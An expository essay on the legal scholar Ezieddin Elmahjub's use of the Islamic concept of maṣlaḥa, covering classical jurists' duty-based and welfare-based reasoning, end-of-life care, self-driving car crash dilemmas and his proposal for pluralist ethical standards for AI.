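# Ezieddin Elmahjub on Islamic ethics and pluralist standards for AI

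## Who Elmahjub is and the concepts he works with

Ezieddin Elmahjub is a legal scholar at Qatar University who writes on Islamic law, ethics and technology. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), he argues that the debate over ethical standards for AI has been mainly Western, and that Islamic jurisprudence can offer reasons that people from other traditions can weigh alongside their own. He proposes "pluralist ethical benchmarking", in which those who set the norms for judging AI draw them from several moral traditions. The word "benchmarking" may mislead readers who know AI, since the proposal involves no tests or scores.

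Elmahjub bases most of his argument on *maṣlaḥa*, the Islamic legal concept of the good that jurists believe divine law is meant to bring people. He worked on this concept for years before applying it to AI.

### Career and writings

Elmahjub earned a master's degree and, in 2014, a doctorate from Queensland University of Technology in Australia. He then held teaching and research posts at Swinburne University in Melbourne, the University of New England and the National University of Singapore. Harvard Law School's profile *Ezieddin Elmahjub* (2025), on the site of its Program in Islamic Law, lists him as associate professor of law at Qatar University and chair of the university's Centre for Law and Development. The Islamic Law Blog's contributor page lists the same professorship but describes him as the centre's interim director.

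Elmahjub first worked on patents and copyright. In *An Islamic Vision of Intellectual Property* (dated 2018 by Cambridge University Press and 2019 in his own profiles), he objects to both of the usual defences of these rights. The first is that they reward creators, which he says overlooks how much every creator borrows. The second is that they lead to more inventions and books. He replies that nobody knows whether weaker rights would mean fewer books, and that a larger total may still leave a minority without medicine.

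He puts a two-layered theory of social justice in their place. Everyone must first have access to the basic needs of life, health and education, regardless of their ability to pay or the effect on efficiency. Only then may a society ask whether exclusive rights would reward work fairly or increase production. Knowledge starts out open to all, because in Islamic belief God owns the world's resources and human beings hold them in trust. Anyone who wants a property right in an idea therefore has to justify it. Elmahjub gives the example of a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an essential drug but has also relied on publicly funded research. He wants society to question how far that company may set the drug's price or stop others from making cheap copies for poor countries.

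Elmahjub already argues for pluralism in the book. European powers and later the United States wrote the global rules on intellectual property, but about one in five people who have to live under those rules is Muslim. He concludes that no single moral tradition should dominate rules that apply so widely. He later makes a similar argument about AI.

Elmahjub also acknowledges in the preface that not every argument in the book comes exclusively from the Islamic worldview. He credits John Rawls on justice, Elinor Ostrom on shared resources, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on human capabilities, and says these authors led him to read the Islamic sources very differently from mainstream jurisprudence. A critic could therefore ask how much of the theory he found in the sources and how much he brought to them.

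After the book he turned to legal theory, then to medicine, then to machines:

- *Islamic Jurisprudence as an Ethical Discourse* (2021) asks what kind of moral reasoning jurists do when they appeal to *maṣlaḥa*.
- *Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care* (2022) takes the answer to the bedside of dying patients.
- *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (2023), with the Qatar University researcher Junaid Qadir, concerns self-driving cars in crashes that endanger life.
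- *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) makes the general case for pluralist standards.
- *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics* is his reply to a critic of that case, Amana Raquib.
- Three papers of 2023 to 2025, which the bibliography *Ezieddin Elmahjub* lists, deal with privacy, ethics and regulation in the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds.
- *From Manuscripts to Digital Corpus* (2025) considers how to organise Islamic legal texts so that AI tools can use them.
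- *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (October 2025), in the same bibliography, evaluates Islamic content written by language models.

He has since helped build a benchmark in the ordinary sense. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 718 items based on 38 legal texts. The best model got 67.65% right and hallucinated (made things up) in 21.25% of its answers. The test measures how well a model knows Islamic law. The 2023 proposal is about which moral traditions should supply the norms for AI, and a perfect score on the test would not settle that.

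### From text to ruling

Islamic law covers worship, contracts, family life, diet and much else. Jurists derive its rulings from revelation and other sources, using a set of methods called *uṣūl al-fiqh*, or Islamic legal theory. Simplified, the procedure has three steps.

The jurist begins with revelation, which consists of the Qurʾān and the Sunna (the Prophet Muhammad's teaching and example), and follows any text that answers the question. Elmahjub often criticizes how modern jurists reason, but he does not criticize this step. In the end-of-life paper, he keeps the texts as the first point of reference wherever they give a specific instruction. His difficulty is with questions on which they give none, and he cites an old maxim of the jurists that texts are limited and social change is limitless.

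When no text directly addresses a case, the jurist looks for one that addresses a similar case and reasons by analogy (*qiyās*). The standard example is the Qurʾān's ban on wine. The jurist first identifies the reason for the ban (the *ʿilla*), which is usually taken to be that wine intoxicates. A spirit distilled from grain also intoxicates, so the ban covers it too, although the Qurʾān never mentions such a spirit. The choice of reason matters, because a jurist who thought the ban had to do with grapes would have no ground for extending it to grain. Elmahjub and colleagues include a similar commercial case in their test, in which a model has to apply the rule against selling what one does not own to someone selling a car that he only intends to buy next week.

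Sometimes a jurist has no starting case close enough for an analogy. No seventh-century text deals with ventilators, for example. The jurist then reasons from *maṣlaḥa*, asking which ruling would serve the good that the law as a whole intends. This reasoning assumes that God wills the good of humankind. Elmahjub reports broad agreement on that premise across the schools of theology and law, including two traditional theological rivals, the Ashʿarites and the Muʿtazilites.

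In practice, the three steps overlap. Elmahjub says jurists appeal to *maṣlaḥa* when they interpret a text and when they extend one by analogy, as well as when no text applies. This wider use matters to his argument because *maṣlaḥa* would be a weak basis for a general theory of ethics if jurists used it only to fill gaps.

Modern writers often translate *maṣlaḥa* as "public interest" or "public welfare", and Elmahjub sometimes uses "social good". But he defines it as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with the divine will, and he rejects the common view that it amounts to maximising benefit. He deliberately leaves open what the good consists of, specifying only that the divine will determines it. Translating the word as "public welfare" settles that question before anyone has consulted the jurists.

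Jurists make the idea more specific through the *maqāṣid al-sharīʿa*, the objectives of Islamic law. The classical list, which Elmahjub takes from the eleventh-century jurist Abū Ḥāmid al-Ghazālī, is the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and wealth. Elmahjub repeats it in his 2025 essay, where he worries that AI tools built for speed will oversimplify these purposes. The list helps a jurist see what is at stake in a new problem, but it helps much less when protecting life would use up a family's wealth, or when two lives are at risk and only one can be saved.

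*Ijtihād* is a qualified jurist's reasoned judgement on a question that the texts do not settle, and the person who exercises it is a *mujtahid*. Two competent jurists can disagree without either having made a mistake in method. Elmahjub cites a well-known maxim that God rewards the *mujtahid* whatever conclusion he reaches. In the end-of-life paper, Elmahjub relies on this maxim to give doctors, patients and families some room to reach different decisions.

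### Schools and fatwas

Some of the disagreement is between schools of law, the established traditions of legal interpretation (singular *madhhab*). Sunni Islam has four major ones, the Ḥanafī, Mālikī, Shāfiʿī and Ḥanbalī. Elmahjub and colleagues add the Twelver and Zaydī schools of Shīʿī Islam and the small Ẓāhirī school, for a total of seven in their test. The schools read the same revelation with different methods, so a question can have more than one valid answer.

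Jurists disagreed even about the wine example. Early Ḥanafī jurists took the Qurʾān's word for wine to mean fermented grape juice, and they forbade some other drinks only in amounts that make a person drunk. The Ẓāhirī jurist Ibn Ḥazm rejected analogy altogether. So an "Islamic view" of anything, including AI, is usually the view of some jurists using a particular method, and Elmahjub chooses among them whenever he states one.

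A fatwa is a non-binding opinion on a point of Islamic law, given by a jurist or a council in answer to a particular question. Many fatwas concern medicine. The review *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support?* found 16 on ending life-sustaining care, half from individual jurists and half from councils. Elmahjub describes one that a Saudi committee issued in 1989, which said that nobody has to attempt resuscitation if three competent specialists think it would be useless for the patient. Councils in Europe and Kuwait later took similar positions. In 2000 the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, the leading Sunni institution in Cairo, disagreed, holding that withdrawing treatment from the terminally ill was a form of euthanasia and that Islamic law forbids it.

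Elmahjub objects less to the conclusion of the permissive opinions than to the jurists' reasoning. They typically begin from an older rule that medical treatment is optional, support it with reports that companions of the Prophet declined treatment, and apply it to intensive care. They rarely ask why treatment should be optional if preserving life is one of the law's objectives. Doctors can also be wrong about who is beyond help, and he cites research that found error rates as high as 23 per cent in such prognoses. He wants a moral reason strong enough to justify the ruling, which he does not find in an inherited rule.

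### Duty and welfare

Moral philosophers give two broad kinds of reason for judging an act right. On a duty-based (deontological) view, an act is right when it conforms to a norm that applies regardless of the total benefit. In the Islamic version, revelation sets the norm. On a welfare-based (consequentialist) view, an act is right when it brings more good than harm.

Elmahjub describes an 85-year-old patient who has advanced dementia and a pacemaker but needs neither a ventilator nor artificial feeding. The doctors cannot give a satisfactory prognosis, and the patient is abusive towards the carers. The family cannot afford the treatment, thinks the patient's quality of life is low, and wonders whether to have the pacemaker turned off. A Western ethicist would probably start with what the patient wants, or once wanted. Elmahjub thinks the patient's wishes carry little weight in Islamic ethics,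 where God owns each life and the person living it is a trustee.

The remaining considerations are the patient's condition and the family's burden. On the welfare-based view, pain, cost and the chance of recovery all count, and the family may have a case. On the duty-based view, none of them can justify an act meant to end a life. As Elmahjub understands it, though, the duty requires proper effort, not a guaranteed result, so a doctor may stop a treatment because it can no longer help the patient, but not because the life has become too expensive.

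Elmahjub finds both ways of thinking in what the classical jurists wrote about *maṣlaḥa*, the duty-based one in al-Ghazālī and the welfare-based one in Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī.

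## Two readings of maṣlaḥa in the classical jurists

In *Islamic Jurisprudence as an Ethical Discourse* (2021), Elmahjub disputes a common view among modern scholars that *maṣlaḥa* is a welfare-based idea. George Hourani suggested in 1960 that the Muʿtazilites might have developed a utilitarian ethics, in which the right act is the one that produces the most good. Sari Nusseibeh later found a utilitarian theory in al-Ghazālī, and Andrew March called conceptions of *maṣlaḥa* "the greatest single example of consequentialist-utilitarian reasoning". Elmahjub argues that this view is unsustainable because the jurists left two conflicting accounts of moral reasoning.

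He begins with the word "utilitarian", which covers two claims. The first is that something is good in itself, such as pleasure for Jeremy Bentham or knowledge and beauty for G. E. Moore. The second is that people should bring about as much of that good as they can. A jurist who holds that God wills the good of humankind accepts a version of the first claim, but this doesn't commit him to the second. Parents, for example, can want the good of all their children and still refuse to harm one to benefit the rest.

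Elmahjub also had a political reason for sorting the jurists this way. John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas wanted religious citizens to put their public arguments into terms that other people can assess. Elmahjub imagines a Muslim who opposes assisted suicide in a liberal democracy. If she says that God forbids it, unbelievers have no way to assess her claim. They can agree or argue back if she says instead that every life has a value that nobody may trade away. But for the duty-based jurists, that value comes from revelation, so when her opponents ask why life has it, she must either appeal to revelation or give a reason that the jurists did not.

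### What reason can know

An older theological dispute lies behind the legal theory. The Muʿtazilites held that people can use reason to tell good from evil without revelation. One of them, ʿAbd al-Jabbār (d. 1025), identified the good with pleasure and happiness, including food, drink, property and escape from danger. He thought it followed rationally that people have a duty to pursue good and prevent harm. The Ashʿarites answered that an act is good because God declares it good. They accepted that people can see what serves their own interests, as *A Critical Review Essay of Anver M. Emon’s Islamic Natural Law Theories* (Koujah, 2015) explains, but denied that seeing it creates a duty.

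The theologians' dispute over whether people know what is good through reason or revelation is separate from the question of whether people should then act according to duty or welfare. The historian Majid Fakhry found a "quasi-deontological" theory in the same Muʿtazilites whom Hourani thought utilitarian, and the jurist al-Shāṭibī later took his values from revelation but chose between acts by their consequences. Elmahjub sometimes conflates the two questions, as when he treats al-Ghazālī's reliance on revelation as a sign that his ethics is duty-based. That reliance shows only where al-Ghazālī's values come from, and one has to look at his cases to learn how he chose between acts.

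### The shield, the boat and the thief

Al-Ghazālī's teacher, al-Juwaynī (d. 1085), held that the good was what God had declared good and would reward, and evil was what God had declared evil and would punish. He let jurists extend a ruling to a similar case by analogy. Where the texts offered nothing similar, he would not let them reason from values alone, and he criticised Mālik ibn Anas, after whom the Mālikī school is named, for doing so. But Youcef Soufi finds that in the tenth and eleventh centuries al-Juwaynī's own school, the Shāfiʿī, gave human benefit a central role in interpreting scripture.

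Al-Ghazālī (d. 1111) allowed some of what his teacher had ruled out. Under tight conditions, a jurist could reason from the five objectives of the law even without a parallel in the texts. In his chapter on al-Ghazālī in *Islamic Legal Thought*, edited by Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky (2013), Ebrahim Moosa calls *maṣlaḥa* a "utilitarian doctrine", but he reports that al-Ghazālī accepted it only when it served the purposes of revelation. For al-Ghazālī, anyone who went beyond those purposes was inventing law. Koujah points out that al-Ghazālī distinguished people's own aims from the Lawgiver's and gave legal weight only to the Lawgiver's.

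Al-Ghazālī's best-known case still looks utilitarian. Non-Muslim invaders advance behind a group of Muslim captives. The defenders will kill the captives if they attack, but if they hold back, the enemy will conquer the land and kill everyone, including the captives. Al-Ghazālī permits the attack because the captives may well die either way and because countless texts show that God intends the protection of the Muslim community.

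He decides two other cases differently. Passengers on a sinking boat may not throw one person overboard to save the rest, because that person's life is sacred too. He also forbids torturing a suspected thief to get information. A utilitarian would find it hard to defend the ruling on the boat.

Elmahjub reconciles the cases by citing al-Ghazālī's condition that this kind of reasoning must serve the good of the entire community. The passengers on a boat are only some of its members. Following the legal scholar Anver Emon, Elmahjub treats the shield case as a conflict between a duty to preserve society and a duty not to kill the innocent. He adds that al-Ghazālī was unsure of his own verdict, calling it a matter of judgement and acknowledging the objection that every life is sacred.

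Elmahjub is right that al-Ghazālī was not simply adding up lives, because al-Ghazālī's condition is more than a demand for a very large number of them. In Muḥammad's first years of preaching, the entire Muslim community would have fitted on a modern cruise ship. If only the number of lives mattered, there would have been a stronger case for a sacrifice to save the people on a full cruise ship than to save the community. Under al-Ghazālī's condition, only saving the community could have justified a sacrifice.

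But consequences still matter in the shield case. The defenders are allowed to attack because of what will happen if they do not, and the argument would be much weaker if the invaders meant to occupy a single town and release their prisoners. Elmahjub concedes that the consequential nature of the reasoning "can hardly be denied". Even if the case is a clash of duties, al-Ghazālī still has to rank the two duties, and he does so partly by predicting who will die. Moral philosophers now call this kind of position threshold deontology, in which a duty holds until keeping it would be catastrophic. Al-Ghazālī's condition excludes welfare reasoning from ordinary cases but allows it when the whole community may perish.

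The thief case is weaker evidence for the duty-based reading than the boat case. In Elmahjub's account, al-Ghazālī forbids torturing the suspect because the social good requires protecting his safety and dignity. A welfare-based jurist could say the same, arguing that everyone is worse off where the authorities torture suspects.

### Pleasure, pain and the number of lives

Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī (d. 1210) begins much as al-Ghazālī does. In *al-Maḥṣūl*, his main work on legal theory, he derives knowledge of good and evil from revelation, repeats the five objectives and borrows some of al-Ghazālī's examples. He then argues that God's rulings suit human nature because they bring benefit and prevent harm. He defines benefit as pleasure and harm as pain, which need no further explanation because everyone feels them. In his view, an act becomes obligatory if it does more good than harm, and people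 must avoid it if it does more harm than good.

This is an odd position for an Ashʿarite, and Elmahjub suspects Greek influence. In a philosophical work, al-Rāzī cites Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* when he discusses pleasure and pain as motives. Elmahjub can also cite Ayman Shihadeh, who wrote a book on al-Rāzī's ethics and considers them thoroughly consequentialist.

Koujah puts al-Rāzī closer to al-Ghazālī. Al-Rāzī also discusses the human shield and defends risking the few captives because saving the majority of Muslims is nearer to the aims of the law. On Koujah's reading, al-Rāzī finds benefit in the law God has given and does not let jurists make law from whatever they think beneficial. Both readings of al-Rāzī may be right, since he compares numbers of lives, as a welfare-based jurist would, but does so because he thinks the law intends it.

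Al-ʿIzz ibn ʿAbd al-Salām (d. 1261) trusted reason more than al-Rāzī did. He thought people could identify worldly goods without revelation, noting that they instinctively respect life, property and honour. He too spoke of pleasure and pain, but he ranked higher goods such as knowledge above physical pleasure. He also recognised that few acts are purely good or purely bad. Jurists already graded acts from obligatory through permissible to forbidden, and he matched these grades to the balance of good and harm. In his scheme, a purely good act is obligatory, and one that does as much harm as good is permissible. By contrast, al-Rāzī's rule, at least as Elmahjub presents it, includes only commands and prohibitions.

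The classical jurists shared some of this reasoning. In *May One Commit Lesser Harm to Prevent Greater Harm?*, Sedick answers a question about the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. He cites an old maxim that people may commit a lesser harm to repel a greater one, and reports that Ibn ʿAbd al-Salām claimed a consensus for it. But the maxim does not specify which harm is greater, so a duty-based jurist can accept it and still hold that killing one passenger is worse than failing to save ten.

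Abū Isḥāq al-Shāṭibī (d. 1388) gives the clearest welfare-based verdict, although he trusted reason less than Ibn ʿAbd al-Salām did. He thought that human intuition about good and evil yields only whims, so jurists must take their values from revelation. They must also consider an act's consequences before judging it, which he held that revelation itself intends. In his view, when the good of the majority conflicts with that of a few, they should choose the majority. Elmahjub reports that al-Shāṭibī would therefore give up one life to save many, the reverse of al-Ghazālī's verdict on the boat. Elmahjub and Qadir later took up the same kind of choice for self-driving cars.

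Najm al-Dīn al-Ṭūfī (d. 1316) held a minority view that goes further than any of these. Commenting on the Prophet's saying that people should neither inflict harm nor return it, he argued that *maṣlaḥa* takes priority over every other source of law, including scripture. He exempted worship and matters where the texts fix a quantity, such as shares of an inheritance. Elmahjub sees a contradiction here, since al-Ṭūfī also says that people learn what is good from revelation, and he notes that al-Ṭūfī gave no concrete example of *maṣlaḥa* diverging from revelation. Koujah's interpretation is milder. He argues that al-Ṭūfī used *maṣlaḥa* to weigh one piece of textual evidence against another, and treated a ruling that causes harm, such as a criminal punishment, as an exception to the general rule. On this interpretation, a jurist may never discard a text just because he dislikes its results, and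 much of the contradiction disappears.

### Elmahjub's hybrid

Welfare-based reasoning became more prominent in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when reformers wanted Islamic law to accommodate modern institutions. The reformer Rashīd Riḍā, for example, permitted Russian Muslims to fight for Russia against Japan, although jurists had traditionally rejected submission to a non-Muslim army. He reasoned that soldiers might gain the rights of other citizens, while refusal might bring oppression on their community. He did not ask whether the war was just. Elmahjub thinks the reformers adopted such calculations under the pressure of events and never argued against the duty-based alternative. Riḍā wrote elsewhere that the law's civil, political and military rules rest on duties such as justice and honesty. The Tunisian jurist Ibn ʿĀshūr (d. 1973) held that the value of a life is not open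 to calculation, even when the person is incurably ill.

From this record Elmahjub concludes that Islamic ethics is best understood as a hybrid. Duties come first and protect basic human needs categorically. Within those limits, people may calculate which act will do the most good. He compares this with Rawls, who held that basic liberties may not be traded away but allowed inequalities that help the worst off. Elmahjub admits that he has not yet worked out which moral problems call for duty and which for calculation.

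Al-Ghazālī and al-Shāṭibī give opposite answers to whether one life may be sacrificed to save many, and the people on the boat can act on only one of them. The disagreement Elmahjub documents therefore does not by itself establish a hybrid. When he puts duty first, he is making his own proposal, and al-Shāṭibī would have had reason to object to it.

### Islamic evaluator relativity

In the 2022 paper on end-of-life care, Elmahjub tries to turn the hybrid into a method. In 2021 he had suggested that the right approach depends on the type of problem. Now he applies both approaches in turn to the same problem, and also considers the identity of the person who has to decide. He calls the result "Islamic evaluator relativity".

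Duty comes first, and it rules out euthanasia and assisted suicide, however much pain they would end. Elmahjub says that al-Rāzī and Ibn ʿAbd al-Salām would agree, since they too regarded the preservation of life as an objective set by the texts. Duty also requires safeguards against giving up on a patient too early. Elmahjub suggests these might include a unanimous finding by a multidisciplinary team that the patient is dying, a minimum wait before anyone acts on a decision to stop treatment, and wider consultation with the patient and family. He worries that without these safeguards, cost calculations would count against old people, disabled newborns and the poor.

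Once the decision-makers have met these demands, they may consider consequences, including pain, prospects of recovery, quality of life and cost. Two groups may then reach different conclusions without either deserving blame. Elmahjub borrows this idea from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A father who rescues his own son when he could have rescued several strangers has not done wrong, because his son has a claim on him that the son does not have on a bystander.

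Elmahjub never expressly says whether the family of the 85-year-old patient may have the pacemaker turned off, but his method suggests that they may not. Duty forbids turning it off to hasten death, and without a satisfactory prognosis no team could agree that the patient is dying. The request therefore fails before anyone considers the cost, the abuse of the carers or the patient's quality of life.

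Suppose that a year later the patient also has advanced cancer, and the whole team agrees that death is near. Turning off the pacemaker might now count as removing an obstacle to a natural death. Even al-Ghazālī, as Elmahjub notes, let dying people forgo treatment. Pain and cost become relevant, and Elmahjub's method would allow one family to keep the device on and another to ask the doctors to turn it off.

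Before the deciders may move from duty to consequences, Elmahjub sometimes requires that the patient be dying and sometimes that the treatment be futile. He criticises other writers for treating futility as a clear idea, but his own definition includes an unacceptably low quality of life. Under that definition, the doctors might call the pacemaker futile today, and so use a judgement about welfare to decide whether the duty still applied, although duty was supposed to come first. He has also softened the duty since 2021, when he described a reading on which killing is wrong regardless of the consequences. In 2022 he calls the preservation of life a "prima facie" principle, one that holds unless something outweighs it, and he says the need to avoid futile treatment may do so.

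Other writers on Islamic medical ethics have wanted a firmer rule. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* describes a method for resolving conflicts among the five objectives. The decider prioritizes the objective with the greatest interest at stake and considers how certain each consequence is. Life comes before wealth because people can replace lost money but not a lost life. This would rule out the family's financial argument. It would help less with a patient in severe pain, since pain relief is not one of the five objectives. Padela (2022), in *Maqāṣidī Models for an “Islamic” Medical Ethics*, asks whether reasoning from the objectives solves problems at the bedside or adds to the confusion.

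Elmahjub ends the 2022 paper by asking that doctors and families be trusted to decide, provided adequate safeguards are in place and there is no good reason to doubt their intentions. He describes doctors as competent, informed and empathetic. Sen's example does not support the proposal very well. The father has discretion because of his tie to his son, while the doctors have it because of their skill, and Elmahjub has already cited research showing how often their prognoses are wrong. The patient's family does resemble the father, but in the pacemaker case it also stands to save money.

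He also relies on the maxim about the *mujtahid*'s reward, although doctors and relatives are seldom qualified jurists. There is some precedent for a wider usage: according to Moosa's chapter in the volume edited by Arabi and colleagues, al-Ghazālī sometimes used *ijtihād* for any informed decision, and he expected even laypeople to know why they followed one authority over another. By that standard, a family would need to be able to give its reasons as well as be sincere.

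The method thus rules out active killing and hasty decisions, among other things. Once a case has passed those tests, the method gives no way to choose between two sincere and informed answers. The maxim itself implies that one answer may be better. In the report that Elmahjub cites from al-Bukhārī's collection of the Prophet's sayings, a judge who makes an honest effort receives two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, even if the error is forgivable, and Elmahjub does not explain how a family could tell whether its own answer was wrong.

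## From maṣlaḥa to standards for AI systems

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* applies Elmahjub's two readings of *maṣlaḥa* to standards for AI. Two families can make different decisions about dying relatives without binding each other. Standards for AI allow less variation, because the same software may affect millions of people who had no say in choosing it.

The article's complaint about Western dominance also appears in Elmahjub and Qadir's paper on self-driving cars. They attribute this dominance to the West's economic and political influence, and point out that the cars will be used in places with other cultures and religions. This is a good reason to include more people in the debate, but it doesn't show that any particular Western norm is wrong. For example, a rule that banks must explain why their software refused a loan may be as good in Doha as in Brussels.

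Elmahjub treats autonomy, privacy, fairness and transparency as areas in which AI creates challenges. They are also standard headings in Western codes of AI ethics, so anything distinctively Islamic has to come from how a jurist would deal with them. For this, Elmahjub draws on both textual and non-textual sources.

Privacy shows why Elmahjub needs both scripture and *maṣlaḥa*. The Qurʾān forbids believers to spy on one another, which clearly bears on an app that secretly records conversations. It is much less clear how the verse applies to a hospital that wants to train a diagnostic model on old patient records with the names removed. Where the texts give no clear answer, he turns to *maṣlaḥa*. On the welfare-based reading, the hospital should weigh the benefit to patients against the harm a leak would do. On the duty-based reading, it should first ask whether the patients gave it this information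 in trust. If using the records would betray that trust, better diagnoses would not be enough to justify using them.

The hospital example illustrates the article's conclusion. Elmahjub argues that Islamic jurisprudence can support both building the technical infrastructure for AI to maximise utility and refusing to treat utility as the only measure of value.

These two positions can be compatible. A government could build data centres for the good they will do and still forbid some uses of them. If that is all Elmahjub means, few Western ethicists would disagree. The positions conflict only if "maximise utility" means that nothing else counts, in which case whoever sets the standard has to choose between them.

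Elmahjub uses "benchmark" to mean a moral norm, backed by reasons, for judging how people design and use AI. For the hospital, one benchmark might be not to reuse what patients said in confidence without asking them. Under his pluralist proposal, Islamic arguments for and against that norm would count alongside others.

### Religious reasons in a shared debate

People who do not accept the Qurʾān's authority need some way to assess those arguments. Elmahjub had already faced this problem in 2021, when he discussed a Muslim opponent of assisted suicide and turned to Rawls and Habermas.

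Rawls thought that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could agree on principles of justice, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. But he limited the reasons people could give in political debate, ruling out metaphysical claims that others do not share. Habermas was less strict and let believers keep the religious foundations of their views, provided that someone translates their contributions into generally accessible language before official bodies act on them. Elmahjub thinks Islamic arguments can meet both men's requirements if Muslims state them in terms of duties and consequences.

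Elmahjub says that if Islamic ethics were simply utilitarian, it would have to accept dangerous research on human subjects whenever the benefit to society outweighed the danger to them. The same point applies to AI. Suppose a company wants to test an unreliable driving system on public roads because the data will eventually save more people than the tests kill. A Muslim on the licensing committee can say that nobody may expose people to deadly danger just because others will benefit later, and the rest of the committee can discuss that.

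The other members might reply that Kant's followers have been saying this for two centuries. That is awkward for Elmahjub, because the better the translation works, the less the Islamic argument seems to add. He can partly answer with Rawls's point that a rule is more stable when many groups have their own reasons to keep it. Showing that Muslims can find a reason in al-Ghazālī is therefore useful even if Kantians already have one. But this argument concerns legitimacy and does not give the committee any new norms.

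Only the Muslim member has to translate, too. She must learn the vocabulary of Western moral philosophy, while her secular colleagues can speak as they always have. Elmahjub was writing in 2021 about Muslim minorities in liberal states, where this may be a reasonable requirement for living under shared laws. It is harder to justify in a global debate that includes Muslim-majority countries, especially if the aim is to make that debate less Western. He still lists Habermas's essay on religion in the public sphere among his references in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*.

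### Five pedestrians and a bystander

The paper with Qadir applies the two readings to a case in which a car cannot avoid a crash. The case is based on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes how the car replaces the trolley, its software replaces the bystander at the switch, and a road with a barrier replaces the track.

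To use illustrative numbers, suppose a driverless car comes round a bend and there are five pedestrians in its lane. It cannot stop in time, and if it swerves, it will kill one person at the roadside. Elmahjub and Qadir report that the classical jurists left two visions of how to preserve life, one akin to consequentialism and the other to deontology.

The welfare-based car swerves, since one death is better than five and al-Shāṭibī would sacrifice one life to save many. The duty-based car brakes and stays in its lane. Al-Ghazālī would not let the passengers of a sinking boat throw one person overboard, because the passengers are not the whole Muslim community, and the same is true of the five pedestrians.

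But swerving differs from throwing someone overboard. Getting rid of the victim helps save the other passengers because the boat floats better without him, whereas hitting the bystander doesn't help save anyone, and the swerve would work even better if the roadside were empty. Many philosophers think this difference matters, and it would allow someone to accept the swerve while rejecting another case Elmahjub mentions, in which doctors end a terminally ill patient's life to give the organs to five others.

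It probably would not have persuaded al-Ghazālī. In his human-shield case, the defenders do not need the captives to die either, since they are merely in the way, yet he permits the attack only because the entire community is in danger. In another respect, the swerve is worse than throwing a passenger off a sinking boat, because that passenger is already at risk, whereas the bystander is safe until the car turns. If the passengers may not sacrifice someone who will probably drown anyway, it is hard to see how the car may kill someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

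The best argument for swerving is that an engineer writes the rule long before the crash, when nobody knows who will be standing where. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a one-in-six chance if it swerves. Everyone therefore has a selfish reason to prefer the swerve, and the engineer has not singled anybody out. A duty-based jurist can reply that the bystander never actually agreed to this, and that the car does single somebody out on the day of the crash.

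Both readings are harder to apply when the outcomes are uncertain. Crash examples of this kind usually assume that someone is almost certain to die. If hard braking instead gave each of the five pedestrians a 15 per cent chance of dying, and swerving gave the bystander an 80 per cent chance, the expected number of deaths would be 0.75 if the car braked and 0.80 if it swerved. The welfare-based car should now stay in its lane too.

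The duty-based reading needs a rule about risk that the boat case does not provide. A jurist who forbids any risk to people who are currently safe would have to forbid driving, while one who allows a one-in-a-thousand risk to the bystander to save five people has to say where the limit lies. In the end-of-life paper, Elmahjub held that duty requires proper effort and not a guaranteed result, which suggests one way to begin. A manufacturer could then meet its duty with good brakes, careful testing and a cautious speed on bends. That would prevent many crashes, but it would not settle what the car should do in the rest.

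### What a pluralist standard would exclude

A regulator still has to approve or refuse each program. If both are Islamic, an appeal to Islamic ethics gives her no reason to refuse either.

She would have grounds to refuse some other programs. A car that hit a pedestrian to protect its own bodywork would fail on both readings, because both put life above property. So would a car that swerved towards the bystander when the other side of the road was empty. But nearly every Western theory would exclude these programs too. Together, the two readings exclude the fewest programs in the most disputed cases, which are where a regulator would want a standard.

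Elmahjub's hybrid would exclude more. If duties come first, the car may not swerve, and welfare calculations apply only to the choices those duties leave open, such as which of two empty fields to steer into. The regulator would then be enforcing al-Ghazālī's view over al-Shāṭibī's. Since both were Muslim jurists, she would need some further reason to prefer one. According to *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub and Amana Raquib also disagree about how he represents Islamic values in AI.

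Elmahjub could instead let different people decide differently, as he does for families at a deathbed. This works badly on a road, because a car that one person buys also affects pedestrians. Each country could choose one reading and write it into its traffic law, much as states have long favoured one school of law. That might work for cars, which mostly stay within one country, but it would be difficult for a chatbot that people use everywhere.

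The most defensible reading of the 2023 conclusion is more modest: it rules out the argument that a system needs no further discussion because it does more good than harm. A developer who argues this still owes an answer to the person harmed, and someone who objects on grounds of duty owes one to the people the system would have saved. Such a standard would make both sides give reasons, but someone else would have to decide whose reasons were better.

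### Whose texts the models learn from

Elmahjub's 2025 essay on AI in Islamic jurisprudence focuses on pluralism within Islam, and much of the problem now lies in the data. He imagines a jurist in Cairo who uses a chatbot to compare rulings from several schools in minutes, but then finds that it cannot read a fourteenth-century manuscript. He sees four obstacles to making such tools reliable.

Far more material is available in English than in Arabic. Companies such as Westlaw and LexisNexis have spent decades building databases of mainly Anglo-American law, while the large Arabic text libraries are harder to search and connect to AI tools. Digital collections of Islamic texts are also incomplete, and the gaps can strengthen the positions of dominant schools.

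Many sources are hard for computers to process, such as faded manuscripts in cursive scripts and recorded lectures in regional dialects. Elmahjub mentions a project that reads common Arabic and Persian typefaces with at least 97 per cent of characters correct. A page of 2,000 characters could still contain 60 mistakes, and a misread mark can change the meaning of a legal term. This obstacle may not last long, since he also cites a newer system, Qalam, that misreads fewer than one in a hundred handwritten words.

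The fourth obstacle, which would remain even with perfect data, is that a language model can produce something that sounds like a fatwa without following the methods of *uṣūl al-fiqh*, as a fatwa must. Elmahjub says models frequently cite books that do not exist and credit scholars with ideas they never had, and he warns of invented sayings of the Prophet. He also fears that unbalanced data will favour major schools, such as the Ḥanafī and the Shāfiʿī, over minority views. He therefore wants AI to be "an augmentation, not a mere substitution" for scholars.

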